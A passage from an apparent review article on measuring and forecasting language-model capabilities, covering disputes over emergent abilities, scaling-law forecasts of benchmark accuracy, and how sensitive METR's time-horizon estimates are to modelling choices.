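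At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the most common result suddenly switched from failure to success. But the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually. The main exception was a sharp change between two and three layers.

A made-up example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. Successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%. The average over many runs rises evenly, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single leap from 5% to 90%, and a 39% chance of seeing a curve that falls at some point. In the real experiments, some seeds gave almost straight scaling curves and others sharp jumps, with the same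 data and training settings.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the clusters. For each answer they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged these values over all answers. This score is continuous, but one badly wrong digit is enough to give an answer a high loss, so it suits a task in which the whole answer must be right. The runs still formed two clusters on this score.

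Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others scored 25% or more. When the share was above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The two clusters at the 10% share also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).

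On a test with four options per question, a score near zero is worse than guessing. The runs in the lower cluster had not learned to give their answers in the required form. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the test's format rather than the subjects it covers. An evaluator who compared only the probabilities of the four options might see a different curve.

In a third experiment, models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb, "does", to the front, while a simpler but wrong rule moves the first verb, "doesn't". With three layers, runs clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored zero. An average of 70% could therefore mean that all the models are inconsistent, or that seven in ten have learned the right rule and the rest have learned the wrong one.

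These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. The difference between successful and failed models is real and remains under a continuous metric, but the chance of success usually changes gradually. Some sudden changes remain even in the whole distribution. No addition model succeeded below a certain size, which was three layers in one series of experiments, and successful runs appeared abruptly at that size. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity the task requires, which can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds. How common such clusters are in large models trained from scratch is unclear, because few developers can afford to repeat those runs.

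### Jumps caused by the mixture of training data

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a jump produced by changing the training data. The researchers invented biographies for 320,000 people, each with five facts such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. For a given mixture, the smaller models recalled almost none of the facts, but above a certain model size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. Earlier researchers who trained models on biographies alone had found that stored knowledge grew in proportion to model size.

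The share of biographies in the training data had a similar effect. For a model with 70 million parameters, the average results over three seeds were:

| Biographies as a share of training data | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled exactly | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%. At the 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even when the model trained for 16 times as long and saw each biography about 3,000 times.

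Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for limited capacity. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mixture, so each additional unit of capacity is best used where it reduces that average most. Suppose one more unit would reduce the loss by 2 on biographies and by 0.3 on web text. If biographies make up 10% of the data, the gains are 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the capacity goes to web text. If they make up 20%, the gains are 0.40 and 0.24, so it goes to biographies. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. If one more unit would reduce its web text loss by only 0.2, biographies become worthwhile even at 10%, because 0.20 is more than 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

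The transitions also appeared in the validation loss (the cross-entropy loss on text kept out of training), so exact match cannot fully explain them. The three seeds differed by only about three points, so the transitions do not look like Zhao and colleagues' mixtures of success and failure. The rise in the table is steep but passes through several intermediate values, so "jump" describes it only loosely. Gu and colleagues repeated only this experiment with different seeds, because of the cost. They found similar patterns when models had to calculate the slope of a line or find the largest of 30 numbers, which memorising examples could not explain.

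### Gradual curves across thousands of models

Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues summarise, looked for sudden transitions in two large sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where one might expect to find them if they were common. One set had 1,186 models and six benchmarks, and the other 4,569 models and six harder benchmarks. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. But even gradual curves can be hard to predict, and the curves in this study often rose and fell in waves. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones, and three of the harder benchmarks showed declines beyond that point.

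This study covers enough models to be a useful correction to claims based on a handful of famous ones. However, combining many models can hide jumps. If ten model families each go from 0% to 100% at a different size, their average rises by only 10 points at a time. Sun and Wang allowed for differences between model designs, but their statistical method fits smooth curves, which tend to round off sudden steps. Their results show that models in general do not gain these abilities at a common size, but are compatible with sudden changes in individual models, including the kind that Zhao and colleagues found.

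### Why a performance curve may not settle the question

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that both sides are looking for the wrong evidence. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if the system has organised itself in a way that allows a new and simpler description. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows. Once they know those quantities, details about individual molecules add little, which Krakauer and colleagues call "screening off". A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence on this view, so no curve of test scores can establish it.

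Krakauer and colleagues list five signs, at least some of which should be present:

- a new organisation that appears as parts are added
- a rapid transition to a new organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- new basic elements for encoding regularities
- the use of abilities from one task in others

They also distinguish systems whose simple parts produce complex behaviour from systems that absorb structure from a complex environment. Language models belong to the second group, because training adjusts each weight to fit a vast amount of human text. An impressive ability may therefore result from ordinary learning, so anyone claiming emergence has to identify both the simpler description and the small-scale mechanism behind it.

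As some networks grow, their test loss falls, rises and falls again. Krakauer and colleagues do not accept this curve as evidence of emergence, because simple linear regression can produce it too. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that in an image-recognition network, the statistical pattern of the weights changed form at the point where the loss peaked.

For language models, Berti and colleagues turn the idea into three questions: whether a compact mechanism inside the network tracks the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. For addition, a researcher could look for activity in the network that represents a carried 1, then alter it and check whether the next digit of the answer changes by one. Finding the activity would not be enough,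 since a network can contain information that it does not use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. The later jump in accuracy would have a gradual cause if smaller models had a partial version of the carrying mechanism, and the case for a real change would be much stronger if they had none. Researchers have not examined most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list in this way.

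The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss the internal dynamics, but concludes that language models' abilities are genuinely emergent. He notes that neural networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to their starting weights. In one study he cites, changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as randomly choosing all the weights again. This sensitivity helps explain why different seeds give different models, but it does not provide the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues require.

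Part of this disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Wei and colleagues defined it by whether an ability can be predicted from smaller models, and the safety concern about abilities that appear without warning depends on that definition. A developer surprised by a dangerous ability has the same problem whether or not the ability fits a physicist's definition of emergence. Internal evidence is still useful to that developer, because a mechanism that forms gradually might be detectable before the score changes.

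### Checking a jump step by step

An evaluator can use six checks to narrow down the cause of a sudden rise on a scaling curve. The first two need no new training.

1. Rescore the saved answers. Use one score that gives partial credit and one based on the model's probabilities, and leave the answers unchanged. If the smaller models were already improving, the original metric exaggerated the jump. The improvement should go beyond what a model could achieve by guessing.

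2. Enlarge the test set, so that rare successes do not show up as zero. If the smaller models turn out to succeed occasionally, plot the results on both linear and logarithmic vertical axes.

3. Add model sizes around the jump. Wei and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models rose above chance on MMLU, but the largest models had 280 billion and 70 billion parameters and the next largest had 7 billion. A line drawn across a gap of 10 or 40 times will look steep however the ability developed. Versions saved during training can fill in some of the missing points.

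4. Repeat the training with different seeds, and plot every run instead of the average. A few runs may not be enough. If 20% of runs succeed at some size, five runs will all fail about a third of the time. Two separate clusters suggest that the models really differ, and the evaluator should then report how the chance of success changes with size.

5. Change the horizontal axis. A rise that looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis may look gradual on a linear one. Wei and colleagues plotted the MMLU results against computation, parameters and perplexity on Wikipedia text. A bend that appears at the same loss in models of different sizes, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues, is probably related to what the models have learned and not to size alone. A linear axis does not rule out a metric effect, however. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language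 Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and found a transition on a linear axis that the loss curve did not show. One of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words, which has the same all-or-nothing quality as exact match, so it should go through the first check too.

6. Ask which score matches the use. An accountant should choose a model by exact match, even if edit distance shows that weaker models were making progress. A safety team that wants early warning of a dangerous ability should also follow a continuous score. If the harm requires a whole task to succeed, and an attacker can try many times, the team should decide on restrictions by pass@k.

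## Predicting a larger model's score from smaller models

Those six checks apply to models that someone has already trained or can afford to train. A developer deciding whether to pay for a much larger model must estimate its performance from smaller ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that engineers want such forecasts to compare designs and judge whether an expensive training run will be worth its cost. Economists and governments want them for decisions about regulation, taxation and safety.

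A developer may want to predict the larger model's score, or only which of several training datasets or designs will produce the best large model. A method that underestimates every candidate's score by ten points will still identify the best one.

Researchers can extrapolate cross-entropy loss on ordinary text more reliably than any other quantity, and much more reliably than benchmark accuracy. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), a formula fitted to low-compute training runs predicted the loss of 112 higher-compute runs with an average error of about 0.6%.

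### From computation to accuracy

In the two-stage method, a researcher predicts the larger model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, then converts that loss into accuracy. Truong and colleagues give the usual formulas, which can be written as

answer loss = a·C^(−b) + g
accuracy = f + (h − f)/(1 + e^(s(loss − m))).

Here C is the training computation and g is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The second formula is an S-shaped curve, with midpoint m and steepness s, along which accuracy rises from a floor f to a ceiling h as the loss falls. Researchers fit the first formula to their own small models. To fit the second, they can also use other developers' models if they can measure both the loss and the accuracy.

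An error in the first stage can grow in the second. Suppose the floor is 0, the ceiling is 1, the steepness is 10 and the midpoint is 0.80. If the first stage predicts a loss of 0.80, the forecast accuracy is 50%. If the loss is actually 0.75, the accuracy is 62%, so an error of 0.05 in the loss produces an error of 12 percentage points in the accuracy. The same error at a loss of 1.20 would change the accuracy by only one point, because the curve is nearly flat there.

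The method can work well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted curves of this kind to training runs of up to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, then tested them on a run with eight times as much computation. The answer loss and the benchmark score both matched the predicted curves, though one successful run is limited evidence.

The direct method fits accuracy as a function of computation, without using the loss. It has fewer constants to estimate and no first-stage error that a later stage could magnify, but it needs small models that already score above chance.

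### How wrong options weaken the link with scale

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that multiple-choice accuracy is much harder to predict than loss because evaluators calculate it from the loss in several steps, some of which also depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the incorrect answers.

The loss on an answer depends on the probability the model gives it among everything it could write, so even the right option may have a small probability. An evaluator divides this probability by the total for all the listed options, then checks whether the right option has the largest share. For simplicity, suppose a question has only two options:

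| | Right option | Wrong option | Loss on right option | Right option's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.9 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Large model, case 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Large model, case 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 0.57 | 1 |

The right option has become twice as probable in both cases. In case 1 the wrong option has gained as much, so accuracy stays at zero. A researcher who had forecast the loss perfectly would still not know which case to expect.

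Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step in computing a score matters, using five families of open models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between score and training computation across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Converting the log-probability to a probability left rank correlations unchanged, because it does not alter the order of the models. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

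The Brier score can remove a jump from a curve without making the curve predictable. Any score that depends on how the model divides probability among the options is similarly hard to predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations need not cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.04 and two wrong options have 0.03 each, so the model answers correctly. If 0.02 moves from one wrong option to the other, they have 0.01 and 0.05, and the model answers incorrectly, although the wrong options still total 0.06. Researchers would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, not just the average, and for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

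This explains the unpredictability of single questions better than that of benchmark averages. The correlations are all for individual questions, and an average over hundreds of questions can rise steadily even when many of them switch between right and wrong. Whether it does has to be tested on whole benchmarks, and two papers from 2025 reached very different conclusions.

### Predictable trends in a minority of tasks

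Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for the relationship

performance = a·e^(c·loss) + b,

which gives a straight line when performance is plotted against e^(c·loss). Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed such a line closely. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: performance fell with scale, rose and fell, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise. The main text gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader might classify borderline tasks differently.

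Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. Comparing models trained on different text requires measuring their loss on the same validation text, and the choice of that text affected the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the validation text came from C4, but the C4 models did better when it was computer code. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, the two groups followed the same trend when the validation text came from C4 but clearly different trends when it was code.

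They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and highlight three on which the trends differed:

- CommonsenseQA: performance rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions: one group's results showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared in the other group's wider range.
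- MMLU: performance improved in both sets of results, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

The BoolQ problem comes from the experiment rather than the task, and more widely spaced models would solve it. The reversal on CoQA is more serious because a developer choosing between two training datasets could pick either one depending on the validation text, even though the models and their task scores were identical.

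### A direct law for accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were far more optimistic. In 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of training text, they found that a simple formula described accuracy Q on 12 benchmarks:

−log Q = A/C^α.

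A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula applies when the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed, here at 20. Suppose α is 0.2 and accuracy is 0.30 at some budget C. Then −ln Q is 1.20, and each tenfold increase in computation divides it by 10^0.2, or about 1.58:

| Computation | C/100 | C/10 | C | 10C | 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln Q | 3.02 | 1.91 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
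| Accuracy Q | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gain in percentage points | | 10 | 15 | 17 | 15 |

One smooth law therefore produces an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis that rises fastest at an accuracy of about 0.37. A researcher who had results from only the two smallest budgets and assumed a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase would forecast 0.45 at 100C instead of 0.62.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing keeps accuracy above zero, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy, Q, to (Q − chance)/(1 − chance). With four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20. They also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy.

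The law was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The mean absolute error was 2.03 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. A good fit to the small models did not guarantee a good forecast. On ARC-Challenge, one two-stage curve fitted the smaller runs better than a more flexible direct formula but predicted the larger runs less accurately.

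Krajewski and colleagues found that most proxies were still closely related to accuracy. They tested the log-probability of the right answer, the evaluation loss and the Brier score, and S-shaped curves relating these to accuracy generally explained more than 95% of its variation. This is compatible with the weak correlations that Schaeffer and colleagues found earlier, because Schaeffer's team looked at single questions while Krajewski's averaged over whole benchmarks.

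Krajewski and colleagues do not explain why the law has this form, but Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible reason in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*. They start from the problem with wrong options, which is that a model that gives the correct next token a probability of 0.28 may rank it first or third, depending on the probabilities of the other tokens. They measured how often 24 models ranked the correct token first in ordinary text. The negative logarithm of that share followed a power law in model size, with a fit about as good as for the loss. If p in the earlier formula for exact match, p^L, is that share, the negative logarithm of the chance of a perfect answer is L times as large, so it follows a power law with the same exponent. This explanation again assumes that tokens are independent, and it doesn't directly apply to multiple-choice questions,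 which don't require a sequence of correct tokens.

### Whether the two papers conflict

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers tested. Lourie and colleagues used other groups' results on a large collection of tasks and tested whether performance was close to a linear function of the transformed loss. They counted a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise as irregular. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training of every model and kept the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. They used 12 popular benchmarks and fitted a curve that can bend. Lourie and colleagues show the effect of the set-up on five tasks, and only one of these, HellaSwag, is among the 12 benchmarks.

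The Apple experiments also support part of the pessimistic case. When the team trained models on C4 alone, programming and mathematics scores stayed at chance, though the law still held on eight other tasks. Krajewski and colleagues also report that forecasts become reliable only once the small models pass a compute threshold that varies by task.

The papers disagree about how far to trust such forecasts in general, and the evidence favours caution. Krajewski and colleagues show that accuracy can be predictable over a modest range under controlled conditions, but results on their 12 benchmarks are weak evidence about the tasks on which Lourie and colleagues found no trend. The 39% depends on the choice of tasks and on requiring a straight line, so it is not a general success rate.

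### Small models that score near zero

The direct law leaves out models that score near chance, but on difficult benchmarks every available small model may score near chance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) shows why predicting in two stages does not solve this problem. The paper uses Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe at increasing budgets, to forecast GSM8K accuracy. The loss on worked solutions kept falling while accuracy was near zero, but the second stage, which predicts accuracy from loss, still had to be fitted to those near-zero accuracies. It predicted almost no improvement, and its errors were 16 to 24 percentage points.

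Adding stronger models from other developers gave a good curve for the second stage. The forecasts were still poor, because the largest Delphi model was close to the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the predicted accuracy. A developer training a model beyond the scale of any public one would not have stronger models to add.

Their solution is to make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution helps choose each token. The hint level H sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. The researchers model accuracy as an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of H and the logarithm of computation, then set H to zero to forecast the larger model's accuracy. For example, if a hint helps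 a small model as much as a hundredfold increase in computation would, the small model's score with the hint is evidence of how a model with a hundred times the computation would score without it.

A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9% on GSM8K. With a teacher, a curve fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted this score to within three percentage points, while a standard direct curve was 13 points too low. Across the main tests on five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Averaging over several seeds also reduced the average error of Delphi's forecasts to 3.3 points, from 10.2 with the original set of models, which mostly had one run per budget.

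Adding hints to a benchmark helps only if better models can make better use of them. Suppose the evaluator gives the model the correct answer with probability H. A model with accuracy q then scores H + (1 − H)q, so any two models with zero accuracy score exactly H, and their scores don't show which one is closer to solving the problems. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem. Only one of the five families was designed for studying scale.

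### Other proxies for comparing models and data

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the next step in an expert's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this idea by giving a model an expert's solution and recording its probabilities at each token. From these they calculate ten measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five choices, and average each in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight. This produces 80 proxies without the model having to generate any text.

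For 18 models ranked on six difficult reasoning benchmarks, a combination of the proxies had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking on benchmarks left out of the fitting. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Loss on web text had a correlation of 0.36, and the best single proxy chosen in advance had 0.54.

Patel and colleagues also used very small models to rank 25 training datasets by how well a model with one billion parameters would perform after training on each. One proxy ordered more than 85% of the dataset pairs correctly, using about 0.001% of the larger model's training computation. Using the small models' benchmark scores instead took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to reach similar reliability.

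Their third test followed a single model with 7 billion parameters during training. They fitted curves for ten benchmarks to early checkpoints, then compared them with a checkpoint about 18 times further into training. The typical error was 0.024 when predicting from the proxies, 0.059 from the loss on web text and 0.055 from computation alone, though the proxies were best on only five of the ten benchmarks. To predict a score in advance, a developer would also have to forecast the proxy's later value. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues did so over about four times as much training, with an average error of 3% of the proxy's range. They found no single proxy that was best for every purpose.

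Item response theory makes it possible to compare training datasets with fewer test questions. Truong and colleagues assume that a model's ability rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, then use the known difficulty of each question to convert the predicted ability into a score. They tested this on 6,612 saved versions of models and 37,682 questions, but used only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate each new model's ability. When they ranked training datasets, the method matched the best older approach on three benchmarks and beat it on four. It produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande, where most questions were about equally difficult and so did little to separate the models. It also needs earlier models' results to estimate how hard the questions are, so it cannot be used immediately on a new benchmark.

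Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy on HellaSwag to within about three points, but Truong and colleagues could not use the benchmark to rank datasets. Ranking datasets is probably harder, because models of the same size trained on different data may differ by less than the error of a good forecast.

### Badly tuned small models

A forecast can also fail because poorly chosen hyperparameters make the small models worse than they need to be. Hyperparameters are training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the loss of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 16, they could not estimate one reliably. With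 64, they could see the law but their estimate was imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate.

Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would therefore all fail to get that close 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. A researcher who makes the same small number of attempts at each size will tend to underestimate the small models most, and so overestimate how quickly loss falls with scale.

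Searching so many settings is practical at these sizes. According to the 2026 paper, one training run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Even with good tuning, curves fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because small models give little information about the loss that would remain with unlimited computation.

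Lourie and colleagues recommend using loss to compare model designs only when the training data stay the same, since models with the same loss then tend to have the same abilities. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that benchmark performance followed a single curve against validation loss when models repeated their training text or also learned from paraphrases of it. Neither finding justifies using loss alone to choose between datasets from different sources, where a reversal like the earlier one on CoQA could recur.

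### Choosing a proxy and testing the forecast

The choice of proxy depends on the decision. To compare model designs trained on the same data, a developer can use the loss, with a few benchmark results as a check. To compare datasets, it is safer to use the probability of correct answers or a measure based on expert solutions, and to check whether the ranking stays the same on different validation text. To forecast a score, the direct law is a sensible first choice if several small models score at least five points above chance. If all the small models score near zero, giving them hints or many attempts can produce a trend to extrapolate.

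Any proxy should come from small models' results on the task itself, and the developer should choose it before seeing the largest available model's results. For example, a developer might have models trained with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 units of computation. The developer could fit each candidate proxy to the first three models, keep the one that best predicts the fourth, refit it to the first four and then forecast the fifth model's accuracy. If the developer instead chose from 80 proxies by their error on the fifth model, the chosen proxy's low error would be partly luck.

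The test should extrapolate about as far as the real forecast. Predicting the score of a model with 3.3 times as much computation, as here, is weak evidence that the method will work for one with 100 times as much. If the planned model is 100 times larger than anything available, the developer could fit the forecast to only the smallest models and test it on the largest. That leaves fewer points for the fit, so it helps to train each small model with several seeds and tune it well.

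The forecast should also beat a simple alternative, such as a curve fitted directly to accuracy alone. Its error must be small enough for the decision. An average error of two points is acceptable when choosing between designs that differ by ten, but not between designs that differ by one. A developer who publishes a forecast should state the training data, the number of answer options, the validation text and the range of model sizes used, because changing any of these can alter the trend. Training after pretraining can also change accuracy, so a forecast based only on pretrained models does not apply directly to the finished product.

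## Reporting progress as the length of task a model can finish

A forecast that a larger model will score 60% on a benchmark does not show what work the model could do. METR, a research non-profit, tries to make results easier to interpret by expressing them as human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than the expert.

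METR's chart of horizons against release dates shows exponential growth, and it has had unusual influence for a benchmark result. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. But the hours on the vertical axis are statistical estimates that depend on how METR chose its tasks, timed people and fitted its curves.

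### From task results to hours

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A program marks each attempt as pass or fail.

METR hired skilled professionals and timed them on the tasks, typically with about four people attempting each one. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, estimates that ordinary averages would have made the lengths about 25% longer. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. The professionals were new to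 each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Each model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. METR then fits a curve to that model's results, which gives its probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The constant h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

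Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50%, the term in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's chance of success varies between tasks, even when they are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. Its results were mixed only on the remaining third, so retrying a failed task would often not help.

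### Two models that change places

The choice of success rate can determine which model appears better. Suppose model A has h = 8 hours and β = 0.6, and model B has h = 5 hours and β = 1. The formula gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 0.8 hours | 1.25 hours |
| 90% | 12 minutes | 33 minutes |

The two curves cross at a task length of about 2.5 hours, where both models succeed 67% of the time. A is more likely to succeed on longer tasks and B on shorter ones. A researcher who can easily recognise and discard a bad result might choose A for day-long tasks, while a company that wants one-hour jobs done without much checking should choose B.

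Neither of METR's horizons is much use to someone who needs a model to be right almost every time. Putting p = 0.99 into the formula gives 14 seconds for A and three minutes for B, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because its data are not good enough to estimate them. Kwa estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible, no model could succeed on more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

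Real reversals are also hard to establish, because they depend on differences in β. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) compared METR's curve with eleven alternatives. The alternative that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gives every model the same β. With the same β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both produce the same ranking. Models may still differ in reliability, but METR has too few tasks to measure the difference well.

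The 50% and 80% horizons both come from one fitted curve with two constants, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. If a model starts to solve more of the longest tasks, its curve may become shallower, which can lower its 80% horizon even though none of its results got worse.

### Better results, shorter horizon

Barry found an odd example of this sensitivity in the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured 50% horizon, about 12 hours. He changed the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made its results strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

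METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The curve is fitted with the log score, which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so these failures make the fitted curve shallower. Because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it, the shallower curve also stays above 50% at longer task lengths. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, and the published and altered horizons imply that its slope, β, rises from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

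A mistake in METR's analysis had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, METR fitted its curves with a penalty on β², a form of regularisation meant to discourage extreme fits. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

Barry also estimated what other reasonable changes would do to the results of recent models:

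| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leave out public tasks | Usually changes by 5–10%; Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40% | Usually falls |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10–15% | Smaller change |
| Correct for errors in human times | Down by about 30%, but possibly by anything from 0% to 60% | Up by about 20%, but possibly by anything from 0% to 50% |

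Developers could have trained on the 34 public tasks among the 228. Without those tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four machine-learning tasks account for almost all of its advantage over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks. Opus 4.5 passed each of the four on between 0% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 on between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised these four. If the scores are genuine, a handful of tasks can change a horizon substantially.

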